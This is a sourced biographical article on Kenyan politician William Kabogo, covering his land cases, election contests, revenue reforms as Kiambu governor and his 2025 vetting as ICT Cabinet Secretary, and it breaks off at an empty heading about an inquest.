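# William Kabogo: from Juja MP and Kiambu governor to Kenya's ICT Cabinet Secretary

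## Early career, business and the Juja seat, 1961–2013

William Kabogo Gitau (born 4 April 1961) is a Kenyan businessman and politician. Since 17 January 2025 he has been Cabinet Secretary for Information, Communications and the Digital Economy. He is responsible for Kenya's policy on artificial intelligence, including the national AI strategy, which the government launched in March 2025 and which runs to 2030. He was previously MP for Juja, a constituency on the north-eastern edge of Nairobi, and then the first governor of Kiambu, the county that includes Juja.

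Kabogo has been an MP, a governor and a Cabinet Secretary (CS). An MP represents one constituency in the National Assembly. A governor heads one of Kenya's 47 county governments. The 2010 constitution created the post, and voters first elected governors in 2013. A CS heads a national ministry and may not be a sitting MP. The President nominates a CS, a National Assembly committee questions the nominee in public, and the Assembly then approves or rejects the appointment.

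The contest for the two elected posts often starts inside a party. Each party nominates a candidate, and where one party dominates a region, its nominee usually wins the seat. A politician who loses the nomination can still run for a smaller party or as an independent. If a seat falls vacant between general elections, for instance because a court annuls the result, the constituency holds a by-election. Kabogo won his second spell in parliament through a by-election.

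### Audit, Mombasa and business

Kabogo is the main source on his own early working life. He told MPs at his approval hearing in January 2025, as Wanjala (2025) reported in *Kabogo*, that he left for India in 1978 to study commerce, came back in 1983 and joined the Auditor General's office as an audit assistant. He found the job boring and left almost immediately. He moved to Mombasa, Kenya's main port, and worked for an NGO, first as a business adviser and later as its executive director. By 2002, he said, he was "an astute businessman" who had made "a little bit of money".

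The Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy's official profile, *Hon. William Kabogo Gitau*, lists Kabogo's degree as a Bachelor of Commerce in accounting and finance from Punjab University. Business Today's *Rwanda vs Kenya ICT CS?* dates his graduation to 1982 and adds a diploma in electronics from Thika Technical School. The diploma is doubtful because Kabogo attended that school as a teenager, from 1975 to 1978, and the ministry lists only certificates in accounting and audit besides the degree.

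The source of his wealth is harder to establish. The ministry's profile describes him as a former chief executive of Toto Industries but omits what the firm did, when he ran it and whether he owned it. The Council of Europe's short biography, *William Kabogo Gitau*, lists investments in logistics, real estate, retail and shipping but names no companies. Nation's *William Kabogo*, a profile written when he was a cabinet nominee, calls him a self-proclaimed billionaire (a billion shillings is a little under $8 million). None of these accounts gives a figure for his wealth before he entered politics.

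In court papers from a suit over land in Runda, a wealthy suburb of Nairobi, Kabogo's uncle states that Kabogo paid off the uncle's bank loan in September 2000 to stop an auction of two plots. So Kabogo probably had substantial capital at least two years before he first won a seat. Court records are also the best source on his property dealings, though they exist mostly because other people disputed those dealings.

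### The land cases

The longest of these disputes concerns a plot on Mvuli Road in Westlands, a commercial district of Nairobi. Aster Holdings said it had bought two adjacent parcels there for Sh6.5 million and Sh4.5 million and merged them under a new title in 1999. The Court of Appeal of Kenya's *Caroget Investment Limited v. Aster Holdings Limited & 4 others* (2019) records Aster's claim that Caroget Investment forcibly invaded part of the land in August 2007. Caroget was Kabogo's company, and he was still MP for Juja at the time. Aster went to court in 2010.

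Kabogo argued that he had acquired the plot legally in 2003. He said the Nairobi City Council had held it and had transferred the lease to Caroget, which paid all the legal fees. The trial court rejected this because the land had been in private hands since 1946 and had never reverted to the government, so the authorities had nothing to allot, Citizen TV reported in *Former Kiambu governor ordered to vacate illegally acquired land*. On 31 October 2017 Justice Elijah Obaga ruled for Aster, holding that the council's title, and therefore Caroget's, came about "illegally, unprocedurally and through corrupt scheme", as quoted by Nairobi News in *Kabogo to fork out Sh100m for invading prime Westlands plot*. Obaga ordered Kabogo to vacate the 5.2 acres and awarded Sh100 million in damages for the years in which the owner could not develop the land.

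Press accounts date the Westlands ruling to either 2017 or 2019 because there were several rulings. The 2017 judgment made Caroget and a number of public authorities liable for the damages. Aster then could not find a registered office or any assets belonging to Caroget. It asked the judge to lift the corporate veil, which means setting aside the company's separate legal identity and holding the people behind it responsible. Obaga agreed and made Kabogo and three others personally liable, as Odenyo (2019) reported in *Kabogo, three others to pay Sh100M damages to firm*.

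The ruling was based partly on Kabogo's testimony to the trial court that he was a director of Caroget. Aster's inquiries showed that the company's two directors on record were Esther Njeri Gitau and a second company, Acres and Homes Limited, which had Kabogo on its board. Obaga called Kabogo's claim dishonest and said he had made it to shield Caroget. According to Odenyo, Caroget's only objection to lifting the corporate veil was that the application was premature, since the court had not yet assessed costs.

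Caroget had meanwhile appealed against the 2017 judgment. According to The Star's *Kabogo to pay Sh100m for illegal land acquisition* (2019), it argued that the Sh100 million had no basis, that the trespass claim came too late and that a company with a title in its own name was entitled to occupy the land. Three appeal judges dismissed the appeal on 6 December 2019, the latest known ruling in the case.

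The Runda suit is still open. Kabogo's uncle, Kimani Kabogo, had borrowed Sh10 million from NIC Bank and Sh5 million from ICDC, a state development lender, against land registered in his name in 1998. When he could not keep up the payments, Kabogo settled the bank loan in 2000 and helped save another plot from auction in 2003. The uncle says Kabogo agreed to hold the land in trust and then sold it without consent. Kabogo raised preliminary objections, which are legal grounds for ending a case before evidence is heard, and the High Court struck out the suit, reportedly because the two men had no formal contract.

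The Court of Appeal's reversal of that decision became public in February 2025, less than a month after Kabogo joined the cabinet, as Gitonga (2025) reported in *Blow to Kabogo as court orders fresh hearing of Runda land case*. According to The Standard, one of the judges, Abidah Ali Aroni, reasoned that preliminary objections alone could not settle such a matter, and the court sent the suit to a different judge for trial. The court decided only that the uncle may have his case heard and did not find that Kabogo had taken the land unlawfully.

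A third dispute surfaced in 2021 over title deeds at Tatu City, a large private development in Kiambu. In this case, Kabogo is the plaintiff. He says he received the deeds under an agreement to buy more land, after paying a 10% deposit.

### Three contests for Juja

Kabogo went into politics in 2002. President Daniel arap Moi was retiring, and KANU, the party that had ruled Kenya since independence, had chosen the 41-year-old Uhuru Kenyatta to succeed him. Kabogo, who was also 41, told MPs in 2025 that he had thought it was his generation's time to lead. He stood in Juja, which has since been split into the Juja, Thika and Ruiru constituencies, and unseated the incumbent, Stephen Ndichu.

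Accounts of that win disagree about his party. Nation reports that he won on a KANU ticket. Another account says he lost the KANU nomination to Ndichu, then beat him in the general election as the candidate of a little-known party called Sisi Kwa Sisi. The second account is very likely right, because a party fields only one candidate per seat, so if Ndichu was KANU's candidate, Kabogo cannot have been. The next election offers some further support. According to the High Court of Kenya in *William Kabogo Gitau v George Thuo & 2 others* (2010), Kabogo defended the seat for Sisi Kwa Sisi in 2007. That evidence is weakened by his having first sought another party's ticket that year, but it would still be a little odd for a KANU MP to end up in the same small party by chance.

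In 2007 Kabogo sought the ticket of the Party of National Unity (PNU), the party President Mwai Kibaki was using to run for re-election. He took part in its nomination but then withdrew, alleging open bias in favour of George Thuo, who became the candidate. In December 2007 the internal security minister, John Michuki, linked Kabogo and other politicians to organised crime involving Mungiki, an outlawed sect known for gang violence, and ordered their arrest. Kabogo rejected the accusation. According to Nation, he invited reporters at a press conference in Juja to compare him with Michuki and say "who resembles Mungiki".

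Thuo won the election on 27 December 2007 with 52,321 votes, 46% of the valid total, in a field of 13. Kabogo received 32,987 votes (29%) and filed a petition in the High Court on 21 January 2008. The hearing was delayed for almost two years, partly because the first judge was promoted to the Court of Appeal. Justice L. Kimaru then heard 18 witnesses over 23 days in early 2010.

The state of the ballot boxes ruled out a recount. Someone had tampered with 66 of the 231 boxes while they were in official custody, and more than 50 of those had broken seals. The electoral commission had also lost the original result forms. The case therefore depended on photocopies of Form 16A, on which each polling station's presiding officer records the count, and Form 17A, on which the returning officer adds up the results for the whole constituency.

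At eight polling stations, Form 16A lacked the presiding officer's name or signature, or the official stamp. At 37 stations, the officer had not given the required explanation for why candidates' agents had failed to sign. At another six, people who were not on the official list of presiding officers had filled in the forms. The returning officer, Watson Mahinda, admitted that Form 17A left out seven stations and that the forms for another five were missing. Two assistants whose names Mahinda could not remember had compiled Form 17A, although the law required the returning officer to do it himself. The form was undated, and no candidate had signed it.

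Officials had also recorded 114,808 votes in the parliamentary race but about 119,000 in each of the presidential and civic races, which were held on the same day with the same register. Kimaru called the gap evidence of serious malpractice. He put it at over 5,000, though the totals in his judgment give gaps of 4,242 and 4,302. The commission had also lent its own staff to run PNU's nominations, which created an impression of partiality towards the party whose candidate then won.

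Kenyan law at the time protected an election from annulment if the breaches had not affected the result, and Thuo's side pointed to his winning margin of 19,334 votes. Thuo added that he had carried the seven omitted stations, so including them would have widened his lead. Kimaru replied that a large margin did not excuse a bad process, and that an election's validity depends on the whole process, not just the result.

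Allowing for overlap, 43 of the stations counted in the total had unsigned, unstamped or unexplained forms. At roughly 500 votes each, they accounted for about 21,500 votes, slightly more than Thuo's lead. But discarding those votes would have brought Kabogo level only if nearly all of them had gone to Thuo, which is hard to believe. The judgment is best read as a finding that nobody could trust the declared figures. It did not establish that Kabogo had received more votes.

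The court did not find that Thuo had cheated. Kabogo had accused him of bribery, of influencing the choice of election officials and of using posters that did not name their printer, but proved none of these claims. The judge noted that Kabogo's own posters did not name their printer either. A PNU council candidate had handed cash to voters queuing at one polling centre, but there was no proof that he did it for Thuo. Thuo's supporters had distributed leaflets defaming Kabogo, but there was no proof that Thuo was behind them. On 16 April 2010 Kimaru annulled the election, ordered a by-election and made the electoral officials pay both men's costs.

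Kabogo won the by-election that September, comfortably beating Thuo. He stood for NARC-Kenya, at least the second party he had represented in three contests for the seat.

### Record as an MP

Kabogo sat in parliament from 2002 to 2007 and again from 2010 to 2013. The Council of Europe biography lists him as MP for Juja from 2002 to 2013, a common mistake that omits the more than two years when Thuo held the seat. The ministry's "two terms" is more accurate, although the second was only the remainder of a term.

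There is little evidence of what Kabogo did with the seat. The most specific claim, in the ministry's profile of him, is that he "ranked fifth nationally" for effective use of the Constituency Development Fund. The fund, which dates from 2003, gives each constituency a share of national revenue for local projects such as classrooms, clinics and water points. MPs of the period had great influence over how it was spent, so a high ranking would be some evidence of how well Kabogo managed public money. But the profile does not state the year or who compiled the ranking, and the two periods in which he could have earned it are years apart. The claim may well be true, but it rests only on the ministry's word about its own minister. The Council of Europe biography credits him with initiatives in infrastructure, healthcare, education and digital access as an MP, but identifies no specific project.

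By the end of his second spell as Juja's MP, Kabogo had ambitions beyond the constituency. Kibaki was about to retire, and politicians from the populous Mount Kenya region, which includes Kiambu, were competing to succeed him as its leading figure. Many people saw Uhuru Kenyatta as that successor. "I am also a kingpin," Kabogo said in 2012, according to Nation. The new county governments were due to start work the following year, and he ran for governor of Kiambu.

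## Governor of Kiambu and two lost elections, 2013–2024

Kabogo won the Kiambu governorship on 4 March 2013 with 487,631 votes, 63% of the total. He had fallen out with Martha Karua, the leader of NARC-Kenya, over his support for Uhuru Kenyatta (Wanyoike, 2024, *Kabogo's Cabinet appointment marks political career turnaround*), and stood for Kenyatta's party, The National Alliance (TNA). James Nyoro, an agriculture specialist, came second with 241,658 votes. Nyoro's party belonged to Jubilee, the coalition that won Kenyatta the presidency in the same election. Together the two men took 94% of the vote, so the race was mainly between Kenyatta's allies.

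### What the first governor took over

Kiambu's new county government inherited both staff and debts. According to the Office of the Controller of Budget's *County Governments Annual Budget Implementation Review Report FY 2013/2014* (2014), about 3,750 employees came from the national government and 1,200 from the old local councils. Their pay took Sh3.7 billion of the Sh6.7 billion the county spent in its first full financial year. The county was still short of people who could budget, keep accounts or run procurement.

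The county received Sh5.8 billion that year as its share of national revenue and raised Sh1.25 billion itself from business permits, parking fees, land rates and similar charges. A governor could do more to increase this own-source revenue than the national share. Kabogo started badly when the High Court annulled the county's first Finance Act, the annual law that sets local taxes and fees.

### Automating revenue collection

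UN-Habitat, the UN agency for towns and cities, assessed Kiambu's revenue system with the county in 2014. Its report, *Supporting Revenue Enhancement in Kiambu County, Kenya* (2017), describes sub-counties running separate systems, which made collections hard to monitor, and many small fees that cost a lot to administer and brought in little. The poorest residents contributed the largest share. Land taxes raised about as much as parking fees, although property values in Kiambu were among the highest in East Africa.

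The county responded by creating a central revenue department and automating collection. Strathmore University in Nairobi was its partner in the automation, according to The Standard's *Kiambu County lauds Strathmore's IT solution*. Kabogo (2016) described the system to the county assembly in *State Of The County Address By H.E Governor William Kabogo*. Eight former councils had each kept revenue records in their own copy of an old accounting program. The county merged these into one central system that issued receipts automatically and let officials track collections as they came in. Residents could request services on a website and pay by mobile money or bank card.

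The main purpose of Kiambu Digitika, which the county had been piloting since December 2014, was to take cash out of officials' hands. At a launch in April 2015, Kabogo said the county still handled too much cash and that he wanted KCB, a commercial bank, to take over. "If an office is holding too much money you will get tempted," he said (Capital FM, 2015). He also said revenue had risen 60% over the previous three months. Fred Matiang'i, who then held the ICT post Kabogo holds now, urged other counties to follow Kiambu's example.

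The 60% is hard to interpret because Capital FM's report gives no base period. January to March is a strong quarter, probably because many permits and land rates fall due then. In 2013/14, before Digitika existed, collections rose from Sh182 million in October–December to Sh483 million in January–March. A 60% rise would therefore be unimpressive if Kabogo was comparing with the previous quarter, but a real gain if he was comparing with the same months of 2014.

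### How much revenue rose

Kabogo made a much larger claim later, when he was seeking the ICT ministry. Wanjala reported that he told MPs digitising revenue collection had raised the annual total from Sh800 million to Sh2.7 billion in 14 months, a rise of nearly 240%. The Council of Europe biography puts the higher figure at Sh2.6 billion, a rise of 225%.

Wanjala wrote that the Controller of Budget's reports supported Kabogo, and listed revenue of Sh1.2 billion for 2013, Sh2.11 billion for 2014 and Sh2.46 billion for 2015. Those labels are misleading because each figure covers the financial year that began in July of the year given. The official report for 2013/14 confirms the first figure, while the second rests on Wanjala's article. The Office of the Controller of Budget's *Annual County Governments Budget Implementation Review Report FY 2016/17* (2017) confirms the third and adds Kabogo's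 last full year in office, which Wanjala left out.

| Financial year | Kiambu's own-source revenue | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | Sh1.25 billion | – |
| 2014/15 | Sh2.11 billion | +69% |
| 2015/16 | Sh2.46 billion | +17% |
| 2016/17 | Sh2.03 billion | −17.5% |

Revenue roughly doubled in two years and then fell. It did not reach Sh2.6 billion in any year of Kabogo's term. The figures he gave while in office were far closer to the official ones. In the 2016 address, he put revenue at Sh1.1 billion in May 2014 and Sh2.3 billion in May 2016, an increase of 109%.

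The Sh800 million starting point may come from the old councils. Nation's *Queries as 14 counties trail councils in cash collection* describes a comparison of what counties raised in 2013/14 with what the councils in the same areas raised in 2011/12. Kiambu was not among the 14 counties that had fallen behind, so its councils had presumably collected less than the county's Sh1.25 billion, and Sh800 million is possible. The figure may also come from the first half of 2013/14, when the county collected Sh386 million, or about Sh770 million at an annual rate, though that leaves out the busy January–March quarter. The claim is wrong with either baseline, because revenue did not reach Sh2.7 billion 14 months later or at any other point in his term.

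Doubling Kiambu's own-source revenue was still a good result. Across all 47 counties, own-source revenue grew by a third, from Sh26.3 billion in 2013/14 to Sh35 billion in 2015/16, according to Controller of Budget figures (the later one as reproduced by the website Afrocave). At that pace, Kiambu would have collected about Sh1.66 billion in 2015/16. It collected about Sh800 million more, and its total was the third highest in the country after Nairobi and Mombasa.

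Automation probably explains a good part of that extra Sh800 million. But the biggest jump came in 2014/15, when the Digitika pilot ran for only about half the year. UN-Habitat, which had advised the county on the reforms, credits administrative reform as well as automation. It says income from taxes and fees doubled in the first year after the changes, but the official figures don't show that large an increase in any single year. The county government's first year was also a low baseline, given the annulled Finance Act and the disorder of the handover.

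The fall in revenue in 2016/17 does not fit Kabogo's account well because the system was already in place. The county collected 66% of its target that year. The approaching election may have made officials reluctant to chase payments, but revenue rose by 13% in Kericho County and 19.5% in Kilifi County in the same year. Kiambu collected 62% more in Kabogo's last full year than in his first.

Kiambu also had a lot of revenue left to collect. UN-Habitat's simulations suggested that land taxes alone could cover more than half of the county's spending, or about twice everything Kiambu raised in 2015/16. The county assembly had yet to pass the laws needed for a simpler land valuation and a new fee on developers. Years later, the county carried out another digital overhaul under Governor Kimani Wamatangi. Revenue rose from Sh3.5 billion in 2022/23 to Sh4.6 billion in 2023/24, according to Citizen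 Digital's *Kiambu county's digital overhaul boosts revenue by Ksh.1B in one year*. Wamatangi, a political rival of Kabogo's, has since claimed Sh5.4 billion in a single year, against a previous best of Sh2.9 billion, The Star (2026) reported. Inflation accounts for some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

### Hospital records and the dashboard

Kabogo also told MPs that he had digitised Kiambu's health systems so that doctors could work seamlessly in all the county's hospitals. But in mid-2016, three years into his term, he was still promising the assembly that the county would computerise all health centres by the end of the financial year and automate 75% of its facilities in the next one. The county may have finished some of this work before he left office in August 2017, but his own statement is the only evidence that it covered every hospital.

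His third claim, that a dashboard showed him exactly what was happening in each county department, is better supported, at least for revenue. The 2016 address describes a "business intelligence system" that tracked collections in real time, and UN-Habitat confirms a major improvement in the county's data management. Neither source describes a dashboard that covered health, roads or other departments.

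Kiambu's other digital work is easier to confirm. The county introduced electronic approval of building permits and, to attract investors, waived the charge for laying fibre-optic cable across county land. In 2013/14 it spent about Sh76 million on ICT, its second-largest development item after roads. Kabogo therefore had practical experience of public digital systems, mostly for collecting revenue.

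### Audits and critics

Auditor-General Edward Ouko refused to give an opinion on the county's first accounts, which covered the 16 months to June 2014, because the evidence was too poor to judge whether they were right. According to the Kenya National Audit Office's *Report of the Auditor-General on the Financial Statements of Kiambu County Government*, the accounts showed Sh6.17 billion in transfers from the national government, but the available records supported only Sh5.37 billion. They recorded spending on assets such as roads and vehicles as Sh1.12 billion, while IFMIS, the government's central accounting system, showed Sh606 million. The county had kept no cash books for two funds worth Sh230.5 million, one of which provided mortgages and loans to members of the county assembly.

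Some of the trouble was not Kabogo's doing. For instance, the national body in charge of the transition had not formally handed over the old councils' assets and debts, so nobody could say what the county owned at the start.

The next year's accounts also had large gaps. Thika Town Today's *REVEALED! How Kiambu County Embezzled Ksh. 895 Million In OneYear* (2016) based its headline on a Sh895 million variance in payments for 2014/15. Ouko had found that the county could not explain the variance, which is a serious failing but does not establish the embezzlement alleged by the blog. He also found that the county had not explained a Sh209 million rise in salaries, according to Nation's *Irregular rise in wage bill puts Kiambu on the spot*. The underlying rise was probably larger, since the earlier salary figure covered 16 months and the later one covered 12.

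Record-keeping seems to have improved afterwards. In 2014 the Controller of Budget had criticised Kiambu for switching between IFMIS and manual records. By 2017 the complaint was about IFMIS's poor connectivity, which affected counties generally. But staff costs rose to Sh5.31 billion in 2016/17, which was 49% of all spending and Sh1.6 billion more than in 2013/14. Own-source revenue had grown by only half that amount.

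In 2016 Kabogo listed the county's achievements, including about 1,400 km of rehabilitated rural roads, 21 mother-and-child clinics and Sh247 million in school bursaries. Several of Kiambu's MPs were unimpressed. Jude Njomo of Kiambu Town and Kimani Ichung'wa of Kikuyu, both members of his own party, were among his fiercest critics.

### The 2017 defeat

By 2017 TNA had merged into the new Jubilee Party, whose nomination almost guaranteed victory in Kiambu. Kabogo's rival for the nomination was Ferdinand Waititu, the MP for Kabete and a former friend. In March 2016 Kabogo had gone to court to challenge Waititu's claim to a degree from Punjab University, Kabogo's own alma mater, but the judge dismissed the case.

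An Infotrak poll taken about three weeks before the nomination had Kabogo ahead by 48.9% to 31.8%, according to Nation's *Pollsters on the spot after William Kabogo loss*. He lost on 25 April by 353,604 votes to 69,916, as Citizen Digital's *In numbers* reported. Kabogo blamed "powerful forces" that he declined to name.

Nation's *The political tide that swept Kabogo and his cohort away* gives a more ordinary explanation for Kabogo's defeat. Waititu had organised a full slate of candidates for the county's other seats, and they campaigned with him at every rally. His running mate was James Nyoro, the runner-up in 2013. Only three of the county's MPs openly backed Kabogo. Waititu called Kabogo a snake and his allies the eggs, and urged voters to burn both. Voters also rejected six MPs and 82 members of the county assembly in the same primaries. Wamatangi, then Kiambu's senator, had stayed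 out of both camps and kept his nomination.

On 14 May Kabogo announced that he would run as an independent and alleged that the nomination had been rigged (Thairu 2017). He also accused William Ruto, then deputy president, of causing his troubles in the party. The August general election gave him a second chance, with a much larger electorate. With 1,886 of 1,963 polling stations reporting, Waititu had 736,925 votes and Kabogo 198,086, according to Pulse Kenya. Kabogo conceded.

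That result does not disprove the rigging claim, because Waititu now had the advantage of the Jubilee ticket. But if Kabogo had lost the primary only because it was rigged, he should have come closer. His vote was well under half what it had been in 2013.

### Tujibebe Wakenya and the 2022 campaign

Kabogo supported the 2018 truce between President Kenyatta and opposition leader Raila Odinga, including their failed plan to amend the constitution, but later withdrew his support. In 2021 he launched his own party, Tujibebe Wakenya, and considered running for president.

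He gave that up to back Ruto. In April 2022 Tujibebe Wakenya joined Kenya Kwanza, the alliance behind Ruto's presidential bid. Nation reports that the pact made Kabogo a principal, one of the alliance's leaders. He would campaign for Ruto as president and for himself as governor of Kiambu.

Kenya Kwanza had one presidential candidate, but its member parties could run against each other for every other office. In Kiambu, Ruto's own party, the United Democratic Alliance (UDA), backed Wamatangi for governor. Moses Kuria, another Ruto ally, was also running.

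The conflict became public on 15 June 2022, when Ruto's running mate, Rigathi Gachagua, led a UDA convoy through Kiambu. Gachagua asked people to vote "six-piece", meaning for UDA in all six contests on the ballot, from president to county assembly member. He was in effect telling the alliance's supporters to vote against Kabogo. Kabogo turned on his own loudspeakers to drown out Gachagua.

Kabogo and Kuria agreed to write to the alliance to ask where they stood. When it did not reply, Kuria kept working with Ruto, but Kabogo broke away. He called the alliance a one-sided marriage, demanded that Ruto explain his choice of Gachagua and suggested that a minor candidate, George Wajackoyah, looked more promising. Ruto replied that Gachagua's critics were "just jealous".

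Kabogo had a reasonable complaint about the six-piece call, since he had given up a presidential bid for an alliance that was now campaigning against him. But quarrelling over it was a bad way to win Kiambu, where support for Ruto and UDA was strong. Attacks on Kabogo spread across social media, radio phone-ins and rallies.

On 13 August the electoral commission declared Wamatangi the winner with 348,371 votes, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Wamatangi Beats Kabogo, Kuria to Win Kiambu Governor Seat*. Patrick Wainaina, a macadamia-nut businessman, received 273,361. Kabogo received 106,980, less than a quarter of his 2013 total. His vote exceeded Wamatangi's 75,010-vote margin, so he may have affected who won, though it is unclear whom his supporters would otherwise have chosen.

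Ruto won the presidency and Gachagua became deputy president. Kabogo then mostly kept quiet, apart from occasional remarks on social media, but he remained hostile to Gachagua. Ruto had also fallen out with Gachagua by the time parliament impeached him in October 2024.

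## Nomination, vetting and the ministry's remit, December 2024–January 2025

On 19 December 2024, two months after the impeachment, Ruto nominated Kabogo as Cabinet Secretary for Information, Communications and the Digital Economy. The two men now had a common opponent in Gachagua.

### Why Ruto chose a former critic

The nomination was part of a reshuffle that also brought in Mutahi Kagwe at agriculture and Lee Kinyanjui at trade. allAfrica quoted Felix Koskei, the head of the public service, as saying the changes would "strengthen the government's ability to serve Kenyans effectively". According to The Standard, Ruto described the three nominations as an attempt to form an all-inclusive government. He had given ministries to members of Raila Odinga's party earlier in 2024, and Capital FM (2024) presented the reshuffle as widening this "broad-based government".

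The three men's backgrounds make the political reasons fairly clear. All three came from the Mount Kenya region, which had backed Ruto strongly in 2022 with Gachagua as his running mate. Gachagua's removal put that support at risk. Otieno (2024), in *Uhuru wins big in Ruto Cabinet shuffle on return of familiar faces*, read the reshuffle as a comeback for allies of Uhuru Kenyatta. Ruto probably wanted well-known Mount Kenya politicians who owed nothing to Gachagua, and Kenyatta's circle was an obvious place to find them.

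The parliamentary debate on the nominees supports this reading. In *The Hansard* (National Assembly of Kenya, 2025), Majority Leader Kimani Ichung'wa acknowledged complaints that people nobody knew were representing Mount Kenya in the cabinet. Minority Leader Junet Mohamed mocked a "senior chief" who was receiving visitors in Wamunyoro, Gachagua's home village. The MP for Kieni said that people in Nyeri, Gachagua's home county, had vilified Kagwe, so the nominations had not won everyone over.

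Kabogo fits the label of Kenyatta ally less well than Kagwe or Kinyanjui. Kagwe had been Kenyatta's health minister, and Kinyanjui had worked in the secretariat of Azimio, the coalition behind Odinga's 2022 presidential bid, which Kenyatta supported. Kabogo had governed Kiambu for Kenyatta's party but later backed Ruto for part of the 2022 campaign. Nation's *President Ruto nominates Kabogo, Kagwe and Kinyanjui as CSs in Cabinet reshuffle* calls Kagwe and Kinyanjui allies of Kenyatta and lists Kabogo separately.

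Kabogo succeeded Margaret Ndung'u, whom Ruto nominated as High Commissioner to Ghana (Muriuki, 2024, *Kabogo, Mutahi Kagwe, Lee Kinyanjui nominated by President Ruto for CS positions*). Eliud Owalo, whom some accounts name as Kabogo's predecessor, held the post before Ndung'u. Kabogo was therefore Ruto's third ICT minister in less than two and a half years. Ndung'u turned down the Ghana job, and MPs complained that officials were nominating people without asking them first.

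### From nomination to hearing

Article 152(2) of the constitution requires the National Assembly's approval of Cabinet Secretary nominees, and the *Public Appointments (Parliamentary Approval) Act*, published by Kenya Law, sets out the steps. Section 7 requires MPs to consider how the President chose the nominee, whether the nominee meets the legal requirements of the office, and whether the nominee's "abilities, experience and qualities" suit the job.

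The Assembly's clerk advertised the hearings on 24 December. The public had until 3 January to object to a nominee by submitting a sworn statement with evidence, according to Parliament of Kenya's *CS Nominees Vetting*. The nominees needed clearance certificates from the anti-corruption commission, the tax authority, the criminal investigations directorate, the student loans board, the registrar of political parties and a credit reference bureau.

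Kisia (2025) reported in *Committee approves nomination of Kagwe, Kinyanjui and Kabogo as CSs* that the public submitted 16 memoranda on the three nominees. Some objected that all three were men from one region. Ichung'wa replied that the law's limits on gender and regional imbalance applied to the cabinet as a whole, which already had at least six women, counting the Attorney-General.

Kabogo appeared before the Committee on Appointments, chaired by the Speaker, Moses Wetang'ula, on 14 January 2025. He relied mainly on his digital record in Kiambu. Techweez (2025), a Kenyan technology site, still described him as having "no known experience" for the post. But according to The Standard, the committee said a Cabinet Secretary does not need a degree related to the ministry because the job is mostly management and policy direction.

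MPs also asked why he had ignored Senate summonses as governor. He said it was unclear in the first years of county government whether governors had to attend, and that he appeared for three consecutive years once a court had settled the question. He said people mistook his serious manner and plain speech for arrogance, a reputation he thought had contributed to his defeat in the 2017 election. He also told the committee he had resigned as chairperson of the Tujibebe Wakenya Party as soon as Ruto nominated him.

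### Social media and free expression

Kabogo said his first task would be to regulate social media. He complained that children could find pornography on TikTok, Facebook and X, and promised to meet the technical staff of the Communications Authority, the industry regulator, on his first or second day (Muia, 2025, *Kabogo vows to regulate social media*). He also proposed banning people who misused the platforms.

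The subject was politically sensitive. Young Kenyans had used social media to organise protests against a tax bill in June 2024. More recently, people had circulated AI-generated pictures of Ruto and other leaders in coffins. Several people who had reportedly shared such images disappeared for a time, and the alleged abductions led to demonstrations. On 10 January the interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, promised to charge anyone who used social media to threaten others.

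Kabogo took a softer line than Murkomen. Kenyans.co.ke's *Kabogo Reveals How He Will Deal With Kenyans Sharing Coffin Photos* (2025) quotes him as wanting "genuine engagement" with the people making the images. He said they would be parents one day and should think about how they would feel if someone put their own father in a coffin. K24 Digital reported that he wanted a long-term conversation with young people because he expected new trends to cause similar problems after AI.

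He thought the existing Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act was adequate in principle but needed better enforcement and regular review. He also said that Kenya had freedom of expression and that one person's freedom should not infringe on another's.

These positions are hard to reconcile because banning individual users is much harsher than dialogue. It is also unclear which law would have let an ICT minister impose such a ban. His remarks about balance left the main question open, since people would disagree over whether a picture of the president in a coffin is a threat or political speech.

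His other plans were less controversial. He told the committee he would consider satellite services such as Starlink for remote areas that fibre-optic cable had not reached. He also wanted to bring investors to Konza Technopolis, the technology city the government is building south-east of Nairobi.

### Declared wealth

Kabogo put his net worth at about Sh3.01 billion, or roughly $23 million. Muia (2025), in *Kabogo says he is worth Ksh.3B*, reported the breakdown:

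| Asset | Declared value |
|---|---|
| Interests and shares in companies | about Sh1.5 billion |
| Land and farm | Sh756 million |
| Residential houses | Sh700 million |
| Cash and current assets | Sh64 million |
| Movable assets | Sh40 million |

These add up to Sh3.06 billion, Sh50 million more than the total he gave. He gave the company figure only approximately, so rounding could explain the gap. About half of his declared wealth was in companies, which are the hardest of these assets for an outsider to value.

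Some MPs thought the total was too low. Junet said he had seen a vehicle of Kabogo's that must be worth Sh40 million, as much as all the movable assets on the list. Kabogo replied that vehicles lose almost all their value "accounting-wise". That may explain the figure, but it did not really answer the objection, because a car can sell for far more than its book value. Another MP asked about a helicopter. Kabogo, who is a pilot, said he had sold it when he could no longer fly as much.

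The declaration did not show how he had made the money.

### The narcotics dossier

Junet also asked about drugs. On 22 December 2010, the internal security minister, George Saitoti, told parliament that police were investigating four MPs and a businessman over suspected drug trafficking. Kabogo, then back in parliament as MP for Juja, was one of the four MPs. The names also appeared in a dossier that the US embassy had given to Kenya's anti-corruption commission about a month earlier.

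According to several accounts of the 2025 hearing, Saitoti tabled this dossier. Nation's *Four MPs named over drugs probe*, a report from the time, gives a different sequence. Saitoti named the five and said they were innocent until proven guilty. Kabogo then tabled his own papers, which he said were from the embassy and implicated other people. Saitoti told the House that Kabogo had already written him a long letter complaining about the accusation and asking for a thorough investigation.

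In February 2011, a police team reported that it had found no evidence to support charges against any of the five. The team had obtained court orders to examine bank accounts and warrants to search some premises. Nation's *Probe fails to link Kenyan MPs to drugs* quotes the team's report as saying it "proved elusive to secure substantive evidence" against the suspects. Kabogo and Harun Mwau, another of the MPs, demanded that Saitoti publish the report, and he promised to table it, according to The Standard's *Drugs Saga In Parliament*.

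The police had no case against Kabogo, but their inquiry was too weak to settle much else. Informers refused to make statements, apparently because they feared for their lives, and the investigating team said civil servants at Mombasa port and inland container depots had hidden information. The EastAfrican's *Police* (2011) observed that most of the conclusions seemed to come from the suspects' denials. It was also unclear whether the team had looked into the dossier's specific allegations or contacted the people who wrote it.

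Kabogo told the committee that he had never dealt in drugs of any kind and that the dossier was poorly investigated. The Standard reported that he also said he had sued some of the people who implicated him, won and received damages. The Star quoted him as saying that he had taken people to court and that "the matter was settled", which could mean a judgment or an agreement. He named no defendant, court or sum in these accounts, so the award is hard to verify.

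In March 2017, a few weeks before the Jubilee primary, a court refused to stop Ferdinand Waititu from linking Kabogo to drug dealing and violent crime. According to The Star's *Kabogo loses bid to stop Waititu from linking him to drug dealing* (2017), the court held that Kabogo had not shown sufficient grounds for an injunction. The refusal was not a finding that Waititu's claims were true.

### The inquest into Mercy Keino's death

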